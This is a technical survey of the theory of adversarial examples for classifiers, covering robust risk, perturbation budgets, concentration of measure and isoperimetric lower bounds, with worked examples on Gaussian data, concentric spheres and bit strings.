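# When must a classifier be non-robust? Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the limits of robust generalisation

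## Non-robust regions, probability mass and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change to its pixels is too faint to see. Christian Szegedy and co-workers coined the term in 2013 for this weakness in neural networks. Battista Biggio's group found the effect independently, and people working on spam filters had dealt with a version of it years earlier, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019).

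Adversarial attacks are easy to find and hard to stop. Researchers use learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, to ask whether every classifier must leave some inputs open to attack for a given kind of data and a given size of change. They focus on the probability that a random input is open to attack, because a few rare vulnerable inputs would hardly matter. That probability depends on how much the attacker may change the input.

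### Regions, errors and distances

The data distribution μ is the probability distribution from which inputs and their labels come. A classifier h divides the space of all possible inputs into decision regions, one per label. The decision region for "cat" is the set of all inputs that h labels "cat", including many images of visual noise that no camera would ever record. So a region can have a huge volume but almost no probability under μ, or the reverse.

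Suppose for now that every input x has a single true label c(x). The error set E is the set of inputs where h(x) ≠ c(x). The standard risk is μ(E), the probability that h mislabels a random unperturbed input.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an adversary may make, and its meaning depends on how change is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. For strings of bits the natural measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Most experiments on images use ℓ2 or ℓ∞, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

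The choice of norm makes a large difference in high dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞ but about 0.55 in ℓ2. If a perturbation of the same ℓ2 size is confined to a single number, its ℓ∞ size also rises to about 0.55, and a change that was invisible when spread across the image shows up as a dot.

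### From standard risk to robust risk

An input x is in the non-robust region if some change within the budget produces a wrong label, that is, if some x′ within distance ε of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x). Robust risk is the probability of this region. The region includes every input that h already gets wrong, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged, so robust risk is never below standard risk. Robust risk also never decreases as ε grows.

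There is a useful way to picture the region. The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. Assume that no change within the budget alters the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). Then h(x′) ≠ c(x) holds exactly when h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which is to say when x′ lies in the error set. An input is therefore in the non-robust region exactly when the error set has a point within ε of it, and

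robust risk = μ(E_ε),

where E_ε is the ε-expansion of E. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, take this formula as their definition of adversarial risk; setting ε = 0 gives the standard risk back. It turns a question about attacks into a question about geometry, namely how much probability a set gains when it swells by ε on every side.

When classes overlap, an input may have no single true label. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, handle two classes by expanding the decision regions instead. Members of class 0 are vulnerable if they lie in the ε-expansion of the region labelled 1, members of class 1 if they lie in the ε-expansion of the region labelled 0, and the robust risk adds the two probabilities, weighted by how common each class is. (Expansion can turn a well-behaved set into one whose probability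 the usual theory leaves undefined. Pydi and Jog show how to repair this, and in ordinary Euclidean space the repair is painless.)

μ(E) can be 0 while μ(E_ε) is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with bit strings whose first two bits always agree. The true label is the first bit, and the classifier outputs the second. The classifier makes no errors on these strings, so its standard risk is zero. But flipping the second bit of any string changes the classifier's output without changing the true label, so the robust risk is 100% with a budget of one bit. No amount of training data would reveal the mistake, because both rules fit every sample perfectly.

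Three claims get run together in this area, and the formula helps to keep them apart.

The claim that some adversarial example exists is true but nearly trivial for any classifier that uses more than one label on a continuous space. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must switch somewhere, and points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. This argument does not show whether data ever fall near the switch.

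A stronger claim is that the non-robust region has substantial mass, meaning that the robust risk at the stated budget is, say, 10% or 30%. The claim that a typical input lies near an error is stronger still. It requires a robust risk above one half, and usually close to one, at a budget that is small by the standards of the data. An attack on one photograph supports only the claim that a non-robust region exists. Attacks on a whole test set estimate its mass from below, because a search can miss harmful changes that exist.

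### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The argument above assumed that small changes keep the true label. Without that assumption, papers that seem to discuss the same thing may be measuring different things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with h(x′), the label of the changed input:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original;
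- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the changed input;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original input.

Robust risk as defined above uses the corrupted-instance definition. It agrees with the error-region version whenever changes within the budget preserve the true label, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. If the classifier is also right on the original inputs, the prediction-change definition gives the same risk. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate image classifier and faint changes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three definitions as close to equivalent in practice.

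Diochnos and colleagues showed how widely they can differ when truth proximity fails. Their inputs are equally likely bit strings, 100 bits long in their experiment, and the true label is 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1 (a "monotone conjunction"). The learner is an algorithm called FIND-S, which starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and then drops the requirement for any bit that is 0 in a training example labelled 1.

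Suppose the list has 20 relevant bits. Strings labelled 1 turn up about once in a million draws, so the training set contains none and FIND-S strikes out nothing. The resulting classifier outputs 1 only for the string of 100 ones, and it is wrong about one time in a million. A random string has about 50 zeros, and an adversary must flip all of them to change the classifier's output. The average distance to an adversarial example is therefore about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, the adversary only needs the classifier to be wrong about the new string. Flipping the ten or so zeros among the 20 relevant bits is enough, because the true label becomes 1 while the classifier still outputs 0, so the average distance is about 10.

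The gap in risk is larger than the gap in distance. With a budget of 21 flips, the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues give an error-region risk of 100%, a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a million and a prediction-change risk of about two in a billion.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S recovered the list exactly when it had eight bits or fewer. A classifier identical to the truth has no error region, so its distance to an error is infinite, yet for a list of eight bits about four flips on average are enough to change its answer. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, the parity function, whose label records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so a classifier that matches the true parity function has an error-region risk of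 0 and a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

Both papers favour the error-region definition because it seems wrong to fault a classifier for giving the correct label. The corrupted-instance definition is easier to check in practice because it requires only the original input's label, which a dataset supplies. It also makes sense when labels are partly random. The choice matters most for perfect classifiers, which always have zero error-region risk but may have a large risk under the other two definitions.

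### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

Suppose two classes are equally common. Inputs from one class have mean θ, inputs from the other have mean −θ, and each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is 3σ, and each input has 3,072 coordinates, as in the small colour image. The linear rule projects an input onto the direction of θ and classifies it by the sign of the projection.

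Along that direction, an input from the class with mean θ sits at 3σ on average, with a spread of σ. The rule errs when noise carries it below zero, a fall of three standard deviations, and this happens to 0.13% of inputs. Now give the adversary an ℓ2 budget. The best use of it is to push straight along θ towards the other class, and the push succeeds if the input started within ε of the boundary. In the language of Pydi and Jog, the wrong decision region is a half-space, and its ε-expansion is the same half-space moved over by ε. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

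robust risk = Φ((ε − 3σ)/σ).

This gives 2.3% at ε = σ, 15.9% at 2σ and 50% at 3σ. No other rule does better at any of these budgets, for reasons covered in the discussion of overlapping classes.

These budgets are small compared with the noise already in the data. A typical noise vector has length σ√3,072, or about 55σ, which is some eighteen times the length of the perturbation that makes the classifier wrong half the time. The noise does little harm because its direction is random, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has almost no component along θ. A random perturbation of length 3σ shifts an input by about 0.05σ along θ and leaves the error rate at 0.14%, whereas an adversarial perturbation of the same length raises it to 50%.

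The budget looks even smaller in ℓ∞. If θ is spread evenly over the coordinates, the adversary can achieve the full 3σ shift by moving each coordinate 0.054σ.

The example also shows that the definition of risk can hide a classifier's vulnerability to perturbations. If the true label at each point is defined as the likelier class there, the linear rule is correct everywhere and its error-region risk is zero at every budget, yet members of each class remain just as easy to push across the boundary. Pydi and Jog point out that, in general, corrupted-instance robust risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart, with no overlap. Gaussian classes overlap, so here this risk is positive for every classifier at every budget.

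In this example, vulnerable mass follows an S-shaped curve as the budget grows. The first σ of budget adds about 2 percentage points, the second nearly 14, and the third and fourth 34 each. The curve then levels off, reaching 97.7% at 5σ. An extra tenth of σ adds 0.05 points at a budget of zero and 4 points in the middle of the curve. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) shows that, under regularity conditions, a small increase t in the budget adds mass in proportion to a power of t. The power depends on the local geometry, and equals 1 at an ordinary smooth boundary like the one here. Huang concludes that robust accuracy at one radius is a single point on a curve, and a poor guide to how fast vulnerability grows near that radius.

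### Training against the adversary

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the right label. Adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss on perturbed inputs. In each round, the program searches around every training input for a change within the budget ε that raises the loss. It usually takes a few steps along the gradient in the direction that increases the loss, moving back into the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The goal is to minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss within distance ε of each input.

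Theorists tend to study an idealised procedure, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which selects, from a fixed class, the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. A classifier makes a robust error on a training example if some change within the budget makes it give the wrong label. Nobody knows how to carry out RERM exactly for a large neural network. Adversarial training approximates it by minimising loss instead of the number of errors, but its search can miss the worst change, and training may not reach the best classifier in the class.

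A classifier that is robust on its training data may not be robust on new data. The robust generalisation gap is the robust risk on new data minus the robust error on the training data. If a network makes robust errors on 5% of its training images and 45% of new ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. A high robust error on the training data means that training failed to fit the examples, perhaps because the network is too small or the search for parameters went badly. A low robust training error with a wide gap suggests that there were too few training examples.

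*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that, with n training examples from each class, the gap for RERM over a finite list of N classifiers is at most of order √(p·log N / n), where p is the true robust risk on the worse of the two classes. The perturbation budget affects this bound only through p. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, just as it would without an adversary. For neural networks, where the list is infinite, the size of the bound depends on what replaces log N.

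### What it means for a region to be irremovable

For the Gaussian classes at a budget of 2σ, the linear rule has a robust risk of 15.9%, and no classifier does better. If a learner has to estimate θ from examples, the natural method is to average the training inputs after reversing the sign of those from the class with mean −θ. With about 600 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate points roughly 37 degrees away from the true direction. The resulting rule misclassifies only 0.8% of clean inputs, but its robust risk at 2σ is 34.5%.

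About 16 points of the robust risk are impossible to remove in the strictest sense. The other 18.6 come from having too few training examples, and with ten times as many the robust risk falls to 17.9%. So the claim "this classifier cannot be made robust" is incomplete without stating what is held fixed.

If only the data distribution and the perturbation budget are fixed, the claim that a classifier must be non-robust covers every possible classifier, including those nobody could write down or learn. The claim holds when the lowest robust risk any classifier can achieve is above the desired level. More data or computing power cannot lower that minimum, so reaching the desired level requires a smaller budget or a different task.

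A non-robust region may instead be irremovable with the available data. In this case a robust classifier exists, but a sample of the given size contains too little information for even a learner with unlimited time to identify it. Bit strings whose first two bits always agree are an extreme case, because no sample of them is large enough to identify the robust classifier.

Even when there is enough information for robust classification, computation can be the obstacle. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) sorts the possibilities into five "worlds" and distinguishes a robust classifier that is too slow to run from one that runs quickly but takes too long to find. Hardness results also differ in what they require of the attack. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) uses a strict standard, under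 which the harmful changes must be quick to compute and must leave every efficient classifier no better than chance. Harmful changes that no feasible search can find pose little practical threat.

Model size also restricts which decision regions a network can represent. A smaller network may be unable to represent any that are robust on the data in question, even when a much larger one can.

Finally, a region may remain only because ordinary training fails to remove it. A robust classifier exists and fits in the network, the data suffice to identify it, and some feasible procedure would find it, but the usual procedure finds a different classifier that is just as accurate on clean inputs. Bubeck and colleagues describe this possibility as "We just have not found the right algorithm yet." They treat it, the non-existence of a robust classifier, the shortage of data and the difficulty of computation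 as mutually exclusive hypotheses. That works for explaining why perfect robustness is missing, but different parts of the robust risk can have different causes, as the 34.5% above illustrates.

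## The case that spread-out data force errors near almost every input

When data are spread widely over a high-dimensional space, every set that holds 1% of the probability, whatever its shape, comes close to nearly every input. If a classifier gets 1% of its inputs wrong, those errors therefore cannot all lie in a remote corner, far from typical inputs. An adversary can move nearly any input to an error with a perturbation budget that is tiny compared with the distances between inputs, so a small standard risk leads to a robust risk near one.

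The argument starts from the formula robust risk = μ(E_ε) and gives a lower bound on how much probability any set gains when it expands. It uses no facts about neural networks or their training.

### Sets that expand the least

Mathematicians describe the slowest possible expansion with the concentration function. Take every set A that holds at least half of the probability, expand each one by ε, and see how much probability is still outside. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest amount left over:

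α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 },

where "sup" is in effect the maximum. When α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows, any set with half of the probability lies close to almost all the rest, and μ has the property of concentration of measure. The name is a little misleading, since the standard example is the uniform distribution on a sphere, which is as evenly spread as a distribution can be.

Computing α(ε) requires knowing which sets expand least, which is an isoperimetric problem. Among flat shapes with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. It also gains the least area when its edge moves outward by a fixed distance, because the length of the perimeter is the rate at which the area grows. On the surface of a sphere, the shape that expands least is a cap, the piece on one side of a flat cut. For a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, no set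 expands less than the half-space of equal probability, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This result is called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

One proof for the sphere turns an arbitrary set into a cap by repeated reflections. Each step uses a hyperplane through the sphere's centre as a mirror. If a point of the set lies on the side away from a fixed pole and its mirror image is outside the set, the image replaces the point. This preserves the set's probability, and a short check of cases shows that the probability of its ε-expansion never increases. Repeating the step with suitable hyperplanes brings the set as close as desired to a cap around the pole, so no set of the same probability has a smaller expansion than the cap. The Gaussian inequality follows as a limit, because any fixed number of coordinates of a random point on a sphere, after rescaling,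 become Gaussian as the dimension grows.

### The bound for Gaussian data

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the error set E has probability δ. Compare E with the half-space H of points whose first coordinate is below t. The probability of H is Φ(t/σ), which equals δ when t = σΦ⁻¹(δ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Expanding H by ε moves its boundary to t + ε. Since E expands at least as much as H does,

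μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + ε/σ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(δ) is −2.33. A budget of 2.33σ raises the right-hand side to Φ(0), or 50%, and a budget of 4.65σ raises it to Φ(2.33), or 99%.

The required budget does not depend on the number of dimensions, but distances between inputs grow with it, so the budget becomes a smaller fraction of those distances. With 3,072 coordinates, two random inputs are about 78σ apart, and a budget of 4.65σ is 6% of that distance. With the 150,528 coordinates of a larger photograph, the same budget is under 1% of the distance.

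Greater accuracy pushes the errors away, but very slowly:

| Standard risk | Half of all inputs lie within | 99% of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ of an error | 4.65σ |
| one in a million | 4.75σ | 7.08σ |
| one in a billion | 6.00σ | 8.32σ |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance from a typical input to the nearest error. The error rate would have to be below 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ for that distance to reach 20σ, which is still about a quarter of the distance between two random inputs in 3,072 dimensions.

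The bound is tight, because the linear rule for two Gaussian classes meets it exactly. The region where the rule misclassifies members of a given class is a half-space with probability 0.13% under that class, and the rule's robust risk, Φ((ε − 3σ)/σ), is the minimum that the inequality allows at that error rate.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on data for which a perfect classifier is easy to write down. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of two spheres with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The label records which sphere. A rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors, and changing an input by less than 0.15 cannot alter the result.

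The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. Next they searched for errors by starting at a random point and taking up to 1,000 small steps that raised the network's loss, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step. Every point on a sphere has the same true label, so any point the network mislabelled was a real error and as legitimate an input as any other. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the error the search found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

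Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain the result. In a random slice, the network's decision boundary looks like the ideal circle. In slices along directions the search had found, the boundary is badly warped, and in one of them the network mislabels the whole circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Such directions occupy so little of a 500-dimensional space that random sampling almost never picks one. The effect also depends on dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, and in exactly 100 dimensions the errors were about 0.7 away.

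Spherical isoperimetry limits how far away errors can be. In n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost all of the sphere lies close to any equator. A cap with probability δ begins about Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n above the equator, which is also roughly the average distance from a random point to the cap. No error set of the same probability can be farther away on average. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the probability begins only 0.10 above the equator.

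Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five training-set sizes, to see how close real networks come to this limit. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the greatest that geometry allows for that error rate. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters showed nearly the same relationship between error rate and distance as a far simpler one.

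The limit does not fully explain the 0.18, though, because the network's errors were somewhat closer than geometry required. A network that makes no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere very probably has an error rate there below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, errors forming a cap would be about 0.22 from the average point, and at lower rates they would be farther away.

The simplest of the three architectures shows what happens when the errors disappear. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

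a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range, so neither sphere contained any adversarial examples. With one million, 325 coefficients were outside it. That network still made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum averages the coefficients, and those that are too large offset those that are too small. An adversary can undo the averaging by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

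The theorem therefore limits robustness only while some error remains, and on this dataset the limit weakens well before the error rate reaches zero. At a budget of 0.15, half the gap between the spheres, the theorem allows 99% of the inner sphere to be out of reach of any error once the error rate falls to a few in a billion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a different kind of method can produce a near-perfect robust classifier here from a modest amount of data. The method links training points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, then assigns each point a number so that the numbers of linked points differ as little as possible. Ordinary training is less dependable. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the squaring network further from a perfect solution, the average loss improved, but adversarial examples reappeared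 after 1,000 steps.

They also drew a conclusion about detecting adversarial examples. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the set of correctly classified inputs as well as to the error set. For Gaussian data and a 1% error rate, at least 95% of errors lie within σ of a correctly classified input. Nearly every ordinary error is therefore also an adversarial example for some nearby input, and adversarial examples need not have any feature that distinguishes them from ordinary errors.

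### Lévy families and product distributions

For most distributions, nobody knows which sets expand least, but Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an upper bound on the concentration function α(ε) is enough. Their proof has two steps because α(ε) describes sets with at least half of the probability, and an error set is usually much smaller.

Let b₁ be a budget at which α(b₁) is below the error rate δ. Suppose that expanding E by b₁ covered at most half of the probability. Then the set S of inputs outside the expansion would have probability at least one half, and expanding S by b₁ would cover at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − δ. The expanded S would therefore overlap E, so some error would lie within b₁ of a point in S. This is a contradiction, because every point in S is farther than b₁ from every error. So expanding E by b₁ covers more than half of the probability. A further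 expansion by b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) uncovered, so the robust risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − α(b₂).

For Gaussian data, α(ε) = Φ(−ε/σ). If the error rate is 1% and the target robust risk is 99%, each budget is 2.33σ. The total is 4.65σ, as before, so the more general argument is just as tight here.

Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the theorem to normal Lévy families, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. These are sequences of distributions, one for each dimension n, with

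α(b) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂b²n)

for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for b gives b₁ = √(ln(k₁/δ)/(k₂n)). The same calculation gives b₂, with δ replaced by the share of inputs that may stay out of reach. Both budgets shrink like 1/√n, on a scale where typical inputs stay a fixed distance apart. Besides spheres and Gaussians, the families include uniform distributions on cubes and balls, random rotations and random permutations. Even an error rate that falls with n does not help unless it falls exponentially. At any slower rate of decrease, a budget that tends to zero still reaches almost every input.

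Product distributions, in which every coordinate varies independently of the others, also belong to the list when Hamming distance measures the change. The coordinates need not be bits, nor follow the same distribution. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand gives

μ(E_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ(E),

where b is the number of coordinates that the adversary may change. With a 1% error rate, a robust risk of 99% requires exp(−b²/n) to be 0.0001, so b is about 3.03√n. That is roughly 168 coordinates out of 3,072, or 5.5%. With a million coordinates it is about 3,000, or 0.3%. On scales like this one, where distances between inputs grow in proportion to n, the budget is of order √n instead of 1/√n, but as a fraction of the input it still shrinks. Hamming distance does not limit the size of each change, however. An adversary who alters 168 numbers in an image may turn them from black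 to white, and a viewer could well notice.

For equally likely strings of n bits, the sets that expand least are known to be Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a certain number of flips of one string. Diochnos and colleagues used this to sharpen the constants. If the error rate is 1%, about 1.17√n flips bring the robust risk to 50% and about 2.34√n bring it to 99%. For strings of 3,072 bits, that is 65 and 130 flips. These constants also come from 2.33, the number of standard deviations between the mean of a normal distribution and its 1% tail, because the number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2.

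*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives another argument, which does not involve the shapes of sets. It covers distributions μ that satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability has to move, on average, to turn μ into some other distribution. For Gaussian data with error rate δ, turning μ into μ restricted to the error set takes an average move of at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). Every move ends at an error, so the average distance to the nearest error is also at most this bound. A 1% error rate gives 3.03σ, which is looser than the true 2.33σ, but the method works in many cases where the extremal sets are unknown.

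### Why random noise seldom finds the errors

If almost every input has an error nearby, random changes to an image might be expected to hit one often. They rarely do. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. As with the two Gaussian classes, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, the error rate is therefore Φ(−d/σ), which can be turned round to give

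d = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate in noise).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, illustrate this with noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which put the boundary 0.23 away from the image. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, similar to the distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions it has length 5.54, so a typical noisy copy of the image is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

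Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. They used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a larger collection with a thousand classes). For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the closest error that a gradient search could find. Most images fell near the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

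They also applied the isoperimetric inequality without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. They used noisy copies of a single photograph, which follow a Gaussian distribution because the experimenter adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ. For any classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(error rate in noise). Five networks, some of them trained on noisy or adversarial images, came close to this limit. A network near the limit can become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. For the median distance to exceed 5 units at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of test images in the same noise.

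An attacker normally starts from a clean image, though, and for clean images the link between accuracy in noise and adversarial distance has only been observed in particular networks. It can fail, as it did for an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network withstood small changes to every pixel, apparently by rounding each pixel towards black or white, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was right only 78.2% of the time, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

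Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out what this geometry means for testing. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius r around the image, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

In 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for noise five times as large as the adversarial change, so no feasible number of random trials would reveal the weakness.

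Their experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes showed the same contrast in a milder form. An attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the size of the successful attack. At twice the size, at least one perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of these images; at five times, for 2.57%; and at ten times, for 41%. With a single flat boundary, the last figure would be at most 0.02%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack missed errors closer than the ones it found. On ImageNet photographs, which have about fifty times as many coordinates, noise ten times the size of the attack changed the label for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

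Sutton and colleagues also found that a gap between the classes makes the weakness harder to detect with random noise. They modelled two classes as the halves of a high-dimensional ball, divided by a flat cut. When the halves touch, most inputs lie so close to the cut that random noise pushes a steady fraction of them across it, however high the dimension. When the halves are moved slightly apart, that fraction falls exponentially with dimension, but an adversary needs only a slightly larger budget.

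It is less clear whether training on noisy images improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain, while Sutton and colleagues found little gain and a large drop in accuracy.

### When a classifier makes no errors

The theorem assumes a non-zero error rate. If μ(E) = 0, the lower bound is zero at every budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that results based on the error-region definition apply only to imperfect classifiers. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise distinguishes between theories in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error and results that hold even at zero error.

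The objection is logically correct. The theorem limits how robust a classifier can be at a given accuracy, so it rules out removing the non-robust region only if the classifier's standard risk stays the same. On the concentric spheres, enough data and a suitable network removed both the errors and the non-robust region.

Zero error is hard to reach in practice. An ordinary network for CIFAR-10 gets about 5% of clean test images wrong, and for Gaussian data, reducing the error rate to one in a million would only double the distance to the nearest error. Testing cannot confirm zero error either, since the spheres classifier made no mistakes on 20 million test points and still had errors elsewhere.

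A more serious difficulty is that image classifiers are not held at this bound. If they were, a network could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Yet adversarial training tends to move errors farther away while lowering accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues reply, correctly, that this is no contradiction, because current networks may still be far from the limit. But a limit that networks have not reached cannot explain why their errors are as close as they are. Photographs may be less spread out than Gaussian data, or ordinary training may leave errors much closer to typical inputs than if they filled a half-space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

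## The case that even an error-free classifier must be vulnerable

If a classifier uses two or more labels, at least one of its decision regions fills no more than half of the input space. The rest makes up at least half of the space, and in high dimension almost every point is close to a set that large. Most points in that region therefore have a differently labelled point nearby, even if the classifier makes no errors.

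### The safe core of a decision region

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a theorem about images. An image made of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Each class c has a probability density on the cube, which equals 1 everywhere if the class is spread evenly over the cube and is higher where its members are concentrated. Let U be the density's maximum value. Under the corrupted-instance definition, a member of class c is vulnerable if the classifier gives some point within ε of it a label other than c.

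Suppose R, the decision region for class c, fills at most half of the cube. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in R and is more than ε away from every point outside R. The safe points form a core inside R, and the proof shows that this core is tiny.

Nobody knows which sets expand least in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues borrow the answer for Gaussian data. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and replace each number z by Φ(z). The result is a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so this map shrinks every ℓ2 distance to at most 0.40 of its original length. Now trace the outside of R back to the Gaussian space. It has probability at least one half there, and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality an expansion by √(2π)ε covers at least Φ(√(2π)ε) of the probability. Mapped forward again, every point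 of the expanded set is within ε of the outside of R. The core therefore has volume at most

1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) ≤ exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

A density that never exceeds U can place at most U times this volume of probability in the core. So a random member of class c is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The printed theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead, which is more than the proof supports. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected exponent.

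With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points of the cube are about 23 apart. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the numbers changes each by 0.018, which is less than 5 of the 255 steps between black and white.

If the classifier makes no errors, however, U cannot be 1. A class with U = 1 covers the whole cube evenly, so a region filling half of the cube misses half of the class before any attack. For the whole class to fit inside that region, U must be at least 2. With U = 2, the bound at ε = 1 is 98.6%. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U rises to 10, but 90% of the cube now lies outside R instead of half. The same argument then shows that at least 99.9% of each class is within distance 1 of the outside of its region.

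A simple example shows where these numbers come from. Let the inputs be uniformly random points in the cube, and let the true label be "bright" if an input's n coordinates average more than ½ and "dark" otherwise. A classifier that computes the average is never wrong. Its boundary is a flat cut through the centre of the cube, and the signed distance from a random input to this boundary is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.29 in any dimension. About 99.95% of inputs are therefore within distance 1 of a point with the other label.

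### How the norm changes the result

The cube theorem also holds in ℓ∞, because a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes no coordinate by more than ε. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an adversary replace any image with any other, and realistic budgets are far smaller. At 8/255, about 0.031, if two classes each fill half the cube evenly, only 6.3% of an error-free classifier's inputs are guaranteed to be vulnerable.

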